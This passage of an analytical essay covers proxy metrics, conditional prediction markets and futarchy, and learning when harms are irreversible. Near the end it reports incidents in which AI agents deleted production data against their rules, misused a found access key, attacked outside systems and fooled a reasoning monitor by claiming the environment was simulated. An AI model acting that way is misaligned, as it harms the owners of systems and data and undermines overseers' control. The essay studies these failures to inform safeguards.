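Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks on informative adverts may predict purchases, but clickbait can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, will probably reduce the error. The city could likewise add soil moisture to its score. It would then be harder, but perhaps still possible, for the system to improve both measures without improving the roads.

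Experience at online platforms is more reassuring. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that an effect seen in a short experiment rarely reverses direction in a longer one. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest indicator, an early measurement of the same outcome.

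This seems to conflict with the job-training data, where the simple estimate did badly, but the platforms mostly judged indicators by whether they led to the right decision. The simple estimate for Riverside would have passed that test because it correctly showed that the programme helped, though it would have misled anyone deciding how much the programme was worth.

An index can also help choose actions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to choose actions meant to raise revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing actions by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

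These successes involved optimizing the indicator far less than heavy AI training might. The workshop participants also described "metric gaming". For instance, people who are active after 7 days may tend to be active after 60, but a company can raise the 7-day figure by sending a notification every seven days, and there is little reason to expect the 60-day figure to rise as much.

### Checking against real outcomes

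Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate an index without some long experiments, but that even a few can be very informative. The city could use the index for quick decisions and follow a random sample of streets until year seven. If the index predicts that 10% of 100 sampled streets will fail, the city should expect about 10 failures, give or take 3. If 20 fail, the index has probably stopped working, and the city can refit it with the new results.

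The sample needs to include actions that look bad by the indicator as well as those that look good. Companies tend to stop experiments whose early results are very poor, so they rarely find out whether those results were misleading. Continuing some of these experiments would let them find out, but it could also expose people to more harm.

Training may also change the system's behaviour faster than these checks can detect. If the developer updates the system every month, there will be 84 updates before the first seven-year results arrive. The city can look for problems sooner by comparing the index's predictions with the streets' condition in years two and three, and by digging up a few streets to inspect the ground beneath them. The developer can also limit how far the system's plans depart from those already checked. This would make the index harder to exploit, but would also slow the discovery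 of better plans.

Finally, testing an index on one kind of action may not show whether it works for another. Workshop participants warned that an index developed from experiments on notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking. An index tested on drainage work could likewise fail for a new road surface that blocks water but becomes brittle after five winters. If no city has used that surface before, the officials will have no long-term records to check the index against and will have to wait or rely on forecasts.

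## Using conditional prediction markets to choose between plans

Officials who rely on forecasts can pay people to make accurate ones. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a bridge closes by 2030. If it trades at 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance of closure at about 30%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, and their buying pushes the price up. In a *conditional market*, trades count only if someone makes a specified decision.

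### One market for each branch

Suppose inspectors will score the city's roads from 0 to 100 in year ten, and a contract pays $1 for each point. The city opens two markets in this contract. Trades in the "adopt" market count only if the city adopts the road plan, and trades in the "reject" market count only if it rejects the plan. The price settles at $62 in the "adopt" market and $54 in the "reject" market. If the city then adopts the plan, it refunds everyone who traded in the "reject" market, while traders in the "adopt" market wait ten years for their payout.

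The plan appears to be worth 8 points. A developer could use this difference as approval to reward an AI system in the week it delivers the plan.

The economist Robin Hanson recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026) that he first posted the idea in April 1996. He calls it *futarchy* when a government uses it. Citizens vote on how to measure success but don't have to judge which policies would achieve it. The government adopts a policy if the markets predict that the measure will be higher with it than without it. The slides for Hanson's talk *Conditional Markets* list other uses, such as predicting a company's share price if it dismisses its chief executive, or unemployment if the central bank raises interest rates.

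### When adopting a plan reveals hidden information

The 8-point difference may not be the plan's effect. Suppose the roads depend heavily on the city's finances, which the officials know and the traders don't. The traders think sound and poor finances are equally likely, and they know that officials are more likely to adopt the plan when finances are sound.

| | Score with the plan | Score without it | Chance that officials adopt it |
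|---|---|---|---|
| Sound finances | 66 | 70 | 80% |
| Poor finances | 46 | 50 | 20% |

The plan lowers the score by 4 points in either case. But if the officials adopt it, the finances are sound with a probability of 80%, and if they reject it, with a probability of only 20%. The two prices are therefore

Adopt: 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 46 = 62

Reject: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54

The traders are right that roads will on average score 62 in cities that adopt the plan and 54 in cities that don't, but the plan doesn't cause the difference. If the officials published the accounts before trading began, the "adopt" price would be $4 below the "reject" price, whatever the accounts showed. If the officials decided by tossing a coin, traders could infer nothing about a city's finances from adoption, and the "adopt" price would be $56 and the "reject" price $60.

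### The dispute over futarchy's flaw

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that this problem defeats the whole idea. Conditional prices estimate what will happen if we observe a decision, but a decision-maker needs to know what the decision will cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same objection in 2015. In one of Dynomight's examples, traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but they have heard rumours that the chair of its board hates him. Firing him would suggest that the rumours are true and that she might go on to damage the company. The share price conditional on firing Musk could therefore be lower even though firing him would help.

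Adopting whichever plan has the higher price would take the choice away from the officials, but Dynomight argues that prices would still be biased by what other traders may find out. Suppose someone thinks a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, which averages 40%. A contract pays $1 for heads, but the organiser refunds it unless the final price is above 50 cents. If other traders are likely to discover the coin's true bias, the bet will go ahead only when heads has a 60% chance. The contract is then worth up to 60 cents to this person, even though they put the overall chance of heads at 40%.

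The bias can also rank the worse option first. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. If traders will learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, an early buyer of B gets $1 if it always lands heads and a refund if it always lands tails. B should therefore trade well above A, even though A is slightly more likely to land heads.

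Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as the market cancels bets below some price. Two traders may agree about everything that could happen when the bets count but disagree about how the coin would land if the bets were cancelled. Any such payout rule gives both traders the same expected return, so it can't get both to bid their true estimates.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, then opened real markets on the two coins. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, B's price soon rose to about 90%. But Dynomight acknowledged that the prices were right by the time the market closed, because the organiser had revealed what kind of coin B was 24 hours earlier.

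Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepted that it would be a mistake to base decisions on the early prices. He argued that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone uses that information to decide. If the price that determines the decision already reflects all the information the decision depends on, the bias disappears. Dynomight had described a harder version in which the market might close on any day, whether or not B's nature had been revealed by then. For this, Hanson proposed holding a separate market just before each possible decision date, with "wait" as a third option.

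A commenter on Dynomight's post argued that a trader can overbid safely only while a refund is likely. A trader whose bids push an option into first place has to keep the contract and loses money if the option is bad. On this view, the market still ranks the best option first, even though the prices of options that are unlikely to win may be far too high or too low. Dynomight cited the two coins as a counterexample and asked for a proof that the ranking holds under stated assumptions.

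Hanson seems to be right about a market that closes at a known time, just before a decision that depends only on its prices. Dynomight is right about how most people would read conditional prices, and neither writer defends reading them that way. A city would struggle to meet Hanson's conditions, because its council would have to either bind itself to the prices or let officials with inside knowledge trade, and trading would give those officials a financial stake in the decision.

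Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, which does less harm than randomly adopting bad ones. In the road example, where officials decide on private information, this safeguard would barely help by itself because ordinary rejections would still far outnumber random ones. The "reject" price would rise only from $54 to about $54.60. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the market should instead count only the random rejections, which would work here. Plans that the officials wanted but rejected at random would score an average of 66, compared with 62 for those they adopted, a difference equal to the true effect of −4.

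### Why every option needs some chance of being chosen

Traders may also have a reason to lie, even if they don't care which plan the city adopts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a hypothetical company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, but it can score only the forecast for the option the company chooses.

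If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company will choose solar, which the expert believes is the worse option. The expert can then expect a score of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and nobody will test the lie about wind.

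Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show how to remove this incentive. The company chooses at random, with a high probability for the better-looking option and at least a small probability for every other. It then divides each expert's score by the probability of the option it chose:

payment = score for the chosen option ÷ probability of choosing it

Suppose the company chooses the favourite 99% of the time. An honest expert has a 1% chance of receiving 100 times the solar score, so the expected value of that score is still 2/9, or about 0.22. Lying about wind now lowers the expected total by 0.32, because the company may test that forecast too. The probability of choosing a plan cancels out of its expected score, so the expert can't gain by changing the decision.

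Chen and colleagues also prove that this randomness is unavoidable. If any option has no chance of being chosen, no scoring rule can give experts a strict incentive to be honest about all the options. The theorem assumes that experts care only about their expected payment and don't plan to mislead others now to profit from a later trade.

Getting honest forecasts this way would cost the city money. If it gives an inferior plan a 1% chance, and that plan would cost $50 million more, the expected cost is $500,000. If it gives each of 100 rejected plans a 0.1% chance, it would adopt one of them about 10% of the time. Payments to forecasters would also vary widely. A forecast that would normally earn $10,000 earns $1 million if the city chooses a plan that had a 1% chance. The city can lower the chance further, but its largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

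A city could limit the harm from random choices by randomising over many small decisions, such as which streets to repair first. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead suggests having experts forecast observable stand-ins for each option's consequences, so the decision doesn't affect their scores. But these stand-ins can mislead in the same ways as early indicators. Chen and colleagues also show that if the decision-maker asks one expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast of every option, a suitable payment rule can make an honest recommendation the expert's best choice without any randomness.

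### Money tied up for ten years

Even with honest traders, the road market has to run for ten years. At 4% interest, $1 in a savings account grows to $1.48 over that time, so traders will pay only about $42 for a contract they expect to pay $62. This lowers both prices by about a third but doesn't change which is higher. The larger problem is that traders earn very little by correcting a wrong price.

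In the version where a coin toss decides and the expected scores are 56 and 60, the contracts should trade at about $37.80 and $40.50 after allowing for interest. If the second trades at only $38, the prices show almost none of the difference between the options. A trader who spots the error and buys can expect $60 in ten years, a return of about 4.7% a year. That is only 0.7 percentage points more than a savings account, and to earn it the trader has to study drains and risk being wrong. The city could invest the deposits and pay traders the interest, but the extra return for correcting the error would be about as small, so the city would probably have to subsidise trading as well.

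Subsidies matter because few people would otherwise trade on such questions. *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, observes that many of the most important questions are long-range, conditional or hard to settle, while sports bets attract much more interest. With few traders, one determined buyer can move the price.

Someone also has to settle the contracts after ten years. By then the city may have changed how it inspects roads, merged with a neighbour or lost its records, and traders will allow for these possibilities in their prices. People who hold contracts may also tamper with the measurement. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists manipulated temperature readings among the recent scandals around large betting platforms. A road inspection score would be much easier to inflate than a thermometer reading.

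### Paying forecasters before anyone knows the outcome

The wait would matter less if the city could pay forecasters without knowing the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose to pay them according to the market's own final forecast. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own probability.
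2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small probability α.
3. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast towards the final one and loses money for moving it away.

If a forecaster changes the probability from q′ to q, and the final forecast is r, the payment is proportional to

r·ln(q/q′) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

Suppose someone raises the probability that the roads will meet a certain standard from 50% to 60%, at a scale of $1,000. They earn about $61 if the final forecast is 70% and lose about $61 if it is 40%. The city would set α to 1/50 to have an average of 40 people whose payment depends on the final forecast, plus 10 who receive the flat fee.

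Paying forecasters for agreeing with the next person would encourage them to mislead that person. Here, at least k others contribute their own information before the final forecaster, which outweighs the effect of any one lie. The final forecaster, who has seen everything, then serves as a rough substitute for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each forecaster's best strategy if everyone else is honest.

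Because the method works without an observed outcome, the city could ask directly how many more streets will fail if it postpones the drains. It would not have to refund bets on the plan it rejects or choose plans at random.

The proof makes demanding assumptions. Forecasters must be perfectly rational, care only about expected money, start from the same prior beliefs, and know all this about one another. Their information must be independent given the true answer, and each must know at least a little that the others don't. Srinivasan and colleagues leave out the cost of gathering information. They also acknowledge that other patterns of reporting are stable, such as everyone repeating the same number, which pays nothing, or everyone swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no".

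For the road plan, the assumption of independent information is the most doubtful. If all the engineers learned from the same textbook that clay drains well, the final forecast will contain the same error, and a self-resolving market will reward them for agreeing. Only a market settled on the real outcome would eventually penalise the error. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical of self-resolving markets and compares them to a bubble with no fundamental value. It describes a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which researchers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. That isn't evidence for the method, because the traders had expected the market to settle on real outcomes. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call experimental tests the most important next step.

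### What happened when organisations tried it

In practice, futarchy is mostly used in cryptocurrency by *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), online groups that manage shared funds through software and votes. The best-known platform is MetaDAO, which launched in November 2023. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a group that wants to cut user rewards by 70%. Traders buy and sell the group's token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market, and the proposal passes only if the token's price is at least 3% higher in the pass market.

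Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) counts 62 decisions by nine DAOs in roughly the first 16 months of the MetaDAO platform. After MetaDAO released its second version in May 2024, traders made 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million. Trading in that period averaged about 246 trades and $54,000 per decision, which is thin by the standards of financial markets. By October 2026, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs. Galaxy is a cryptocurrency firm with a commercial interest in the sector, and its figures measure how much the markets are used, not the quality of the decisions.

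Some anecdotal evidence suggests that manipulation is difficult. In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, a founder recalls that one man proposed to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price and spent $250,000 trying to raise the pass price. Other traders bet against him and the proposal failed. But manipulation can do harm without succeeding. In a laboratory experiment, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that when managers merely suspected manipulation, they relied too little on market prices and chose worse policies as a result.

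MetaDAO avoids the long wait because it judges plans by the price of a token, which traders can sell as soon as the group has decided. That price already reflects what buyers expect in later years. A city can't do the same for its roads, because it has no tradable asset whose price reflects their condition.

Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, compared futarchy with an expert committee in 2025. A market and the network's Grants Council chose from the same 22 projects, and each picked five to receive 100,000 Optimism tokens. Optimism judged the picks by how much their *total value locked*, the money users have deposited in a project, grew over 84 days. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

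The market and the council both chose two of the same projects. The market's other three picks grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's other three. Most of this lead came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst. With three projects on each side, this is very weak evidence that the market chose better.

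The forecasts were poor. Traders expected the market's five picks to grow by about $239 million in total, but a commenter put the actual figure at about $31 million. Their favourite, Rocket Pool, had a forecast of $59 million but stayed at zero, apparently because people misunderstood which deposits counted. Optimism suspects that traders could inflate forecasts without harm to themselves because they were using play money, and that some projects raised their own forecasts to try to win grants. Servan-Schreiber, who has made a living from prediction markets for 25 years, says play money can work, citing an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago. If he is right, the incentive to win grants may have distorted the forecasts more than play money did.

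Growth after a grant does not show that the grant caused it. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for each project's earlier trend. A market that ranks projects by expected growth can favour those that would have grown without a grant. The Uniswap Foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets launch for Unichain lending protocols* announced a follow-up for July 2025, in which a market would award a $100,000 grant and settle after 30 days.

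The Manifold newsletter also reports a rock-paper-scissors match in which moves chosen using the site's markets beat a human opponent 4–3. Random moves would win such a match about half the time. None of these trials checked a forecast of more than a few months against the real outcome.

### AI traders

AI systems could increase trading in thin markets. They already forecast short-term questions about as well as the best human forecasters, and they could research thousands of small conditional questions that would never be worth a person's time. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) used learning algorithms as the forecasters in a decision market, but it predates current AI systems. Nobody seems to have published a test of current systems as traders in a long-term conditional market.

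Copies of one model would make a poor group of traders, because they share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. This is especially serious in a self-resolving market, where a thousand copies would confirm one another's errors and be paid for doing so. The system that drafted the road plan would also have an incentive to trade in the plan's favour if the system's reward depended on the price.

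### Accurate forecasts of the wrong measure

Better traders will not help if the contract measures the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues warn in their paper on MONA that a market may correctly predict a high measured reward for a plan that nobody would want.

Suppose contracts in the earlier road-sensor example pay according to the sensors' readings. Well-informed traders will then price the clustered layout above the spread-out one. Officials who follow the prices will choose the trick, and they will choose it more reliably if the market is more accurate.

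Futarchy depends on voters choosing a measure that stays useful when people and AI systems look for ways to raise it. Optimism's measure was in dollars, so, as a commenter pointed out, a project's total could rise just because its tokens had become more expensive, without anyone depositing more. The city could settle its contracts on an independent survey of randomly chosen streets instead of the sensors. That would be harder to exploit, but it would still miss flooded basements.

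## Harms that cannot be undone when the feedback arrives

Learning from mistakes works only if people survive them and can still afford to repair the damage. If the outer streets fail in year seven, the city can rebuild them and use what it has learned to correct its forecasts, simulator and early indicators, so its next plan will probably be better. If a neglected drain floods a basement flat and someone drowns, the city can learn from that too, but it can't undo the death.

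### Low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If a chatbot starts recommending bad restaurants, a few people will eat poor meals before its developer can retrain it on the complaints. In a *high-stakes* situation, a few decisions can do serious damage before retraining changes the system's behaviour. An AI system that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training would create such a situation.

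Suppose a system makes T decisions, each of which can lose at most ρ, and makes k decisions before the developer can retrain it on the result of the first. Christiano's goal for low-stakes settings is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ·k·√T

With ρ = $1 and a million decisions, the system can lose at most $1 million. If k is 10 and the constant is 1, the formula gives $10,000, so retraining prevents nearly all of the possible loss. If k is 1,000, the formula gives $1 million, which equals the maximum loss, so it doesn't guarantee that retraining prevents any of it.

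When effects appear late, more decisions are made before anyone sees the results, so decisions that look minor one at a time can become high-stakes together. For example, 1,000 cities could adopt plans from the same system before the first street fails. Christiano warns that even if every big change takes thousands of small steps, the world could still gradually deteriorate if people can't understand what AI systems are doing.

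### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and more information is coming. They were writing about development that destroys natural areas.

Suppose the city could use a new road sealant that might poison the groundwater. There is a 0.9 probability that the sealant is safe, in which case it is worth 100. If it is unsafe, the city permanently loses 500. A trial would reveal whether it is safe and would cost 10, including the delay. The table also shows the case where the city could clean the water and would lose only 20 if the sealant were unsafe.

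| | Permanent harm | Repairable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88 |
| Wait for the trial | 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 | 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 |

In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the harm is permanent and large enough. The trial costs 10 and avoids a 10% chance of the loss, so the loss must be greater than 100.

The value of waiting also depends on how likely the trial is to detect a harmful sealant. If that probability is s, waiting is worth 30 + 50s, which is better than acting now only if s is above 0.2. In a one-year trial, s might be too low if the poison takes ten years to reach the groundwater.

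### Why trial and error can't be both complete and safe

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this approach assumes catastrophe is impossible. Researchers typically assume either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent returns to the start after each episode, which is possible in a game but not in a city.

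*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot know in advance which is which. Trying an unknown action may leave it in Hell with no way back, but avoiding unknown actions may mean missing Heaven. Without another source of information, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

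Some measures of success don't detect this failure because they compare the agent with the best anyone could do from its current position. An agent in Hell performs perfectly by that standard, because every action there is equally bad.

A low average error rate isn't enough to prevent irreversible harm, because small risks add up over many actions. In their 2024 model, Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step rather than adding up rewards, since later rewards could then make up for an earlier disaster.

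### Asking for help

The agent in this model can ask a mentor what to do, as an AI doctor might ask a human doctor. Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

They then give an algorithm that does better under further assumptions. Over time, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero. The agent asks when a situation is unlike those it has already asked about. For this to work, advice about one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's choice there, the assumption is

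|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some fixed number L. The mentor must also follow a fixed rule from a family that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless.

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, in a world with unlimited situations and no resets. But the guarantee can improve very slowly. If n features describe each situation, the upper bound on average loss per step over T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about 4 million times as many with ten. These are worst-case bounds, and practical problems may be easier.

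This approach doesn't have to wait for late effects, because the agent learns from the mentor's choices and never observes the payoffs. But the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so asking for help depends on the mentor's foresight, just as approval depends on the approver's.

### Agents that acted before anyone reviewed the action

Today's agents don't always ask before taking destructive actions, even when their instructions require it. Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he recounts how a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's database in April 2026. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the real data and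 the backups. This took nine seconds. The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data.

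In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted data from a live database and told the user that he couldn't restore it. According to Fortune (2025), he then recovered it himself. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how an agent's command wiped the infrastructure behind a course platform, and how he got the database back. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a set-up mistake on a new laptop, which made the software misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Some losses may not be recoverable. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work.

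Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026 but didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August.

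We can't tell from these accounts how often agents cause such damage, but they show that reviewing an action afterwards can be too late even when its effects are immediate. The January incident also supports the case for asking for help, because an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

### Undo functions and approval

An undo function gives people time to notice a mistake. When PocketOS lost its data, Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its interface for other programs carried them out at once. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface. This change is easy to make, and it would have made the PocketOS accident much less serious, because Crane noticed within minutes. It would not help with a mistake that takes longer to notice, such as Anthropic's January incident, which went unnoticed for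 about seven months.

Undo functions also cover only the kinds of damage their designers planned for. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS got. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. Some harms have no undo function at all, such as an intruder copying a company's data.

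Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake that would cost $100,000, and a reviewer who spends $5 worth of time on each deletion catches 90% of the mistakes. Each review then prevents $90 in losses on average. Reviewing every file an agent reads would mostly waste time, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests a day may stop reading them.

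AI monitors could do some of this work. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its four incidents. But another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated.

An approval rule also requires someone to know which actions are irreversible. That is fairly easy to judge when the action is deleting a database. It is harder with the road plan, because postponing drainage work becomes irreversible only gradually. The city can reverse its decision cheaply in year one, but not after water has washed away the ground under the streets. Officials could set a date by which they must either do the work or approve another delay, though they would still need a forecast to choose the date.

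### Staged release and the 14-day wait

A developer can also limit harm by releasing a system to a small share of its users first. Suppose the system will eventually have 10 million users and will seriously harm one in 10,000. If the developer starts with 100,000 users, about 10 people will be harmed instead of 1,000, provided the harm appears before the next stage. But if the harm takes two years to appear and full release comes after three months, all 10 million people will be using the system before anyone sees the first case. A small first stage can also miss rare disasters, as a small number of simulations can. And it offers little protection if a single copy of the system could do enormous damage.

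Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. During a pause like this, the developer can still use new models internally, including to build their successors.

Anthropic is therefore also trying out a waiting period. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that for 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He has also proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days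 at first, which a government agency could extend.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates how much time such waits would add. The table gives median delays from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assuming developers keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain.

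| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland considers the 14-day wait useful, partly as practice for longer ones. Häggström (2026) is far more critical in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of models would put AI beyond human control, in which case the waits would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days.

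Besides gaining time, developers can use a wait to find a problem before a model helps to build the next one. Two weeks is long enough for many tests, and each of the runs in Anthropic's four incidents took less than two days. But Anthropic took about seven months to find one of those incidents, and its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment that severe. So in a 14-day wait, developers are likely to catch problems they already know how to look for and miss many others. The wait would be more useful if the developer had to pass specified tests before it could end.

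### Dangers that nobody can safely test

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), explains why more testing can't fully replace experience. Developers can't safely put an AI system in a position to cause serious harm just to see whether it does. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real danger.

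In most fields, later results correct mistaken judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. That mistake did little harm before it was corrected, but a mistaken judgment that an AI system is safe could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

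Anthropic ran into this limit when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do if they believed the harm was real.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest for failures after which nobody can make corrections. Developers can still learn from smaller failures. For example, Anthropic added tests after its incidents for the behaviour that its earlier checks had missed. How much such lessons help depends on how closely serious failures resemble the smaller ones that come first.

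### What caution costs

Delay can also cause permanent harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. He expects AI to speed up medical research greatly, so a slower pace could be fatal for some patients. In the sealant example, acting now carries a 10% chance of a permanent loss of 500, which is an expected loss of 50. Waiting is better only if the loss from delay is smaller than that. If a year's delay caused a loss of 60, acting now would be better.

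People can also overestimate the harm of waiting, as did the doctors who thought it would be unethical to withhold the heart drugs that turned out to increase deaths.

Slowing down also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged, according to Lotz. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down but calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes that developers can make the risks very small, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. Since the United States isn't many years ahead of China, he concludes that this probably requires an international agreement. Häggström thinks a company on course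 to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Much of this dispute is about how long it would take to learn to build such systems safely, since a wait of a few months helps much more if that takes one year than if it takes twenty.

The drains deteriorate while the officials deliberate over the road plan, so waiting also has consequences. The officials could divide the decision by repairing the drains now, which costs money but closes off few options, and delaying choices that are hard to reverse. For example, they could try an untested sealant on a few streets before deciding whether to use it across the city.
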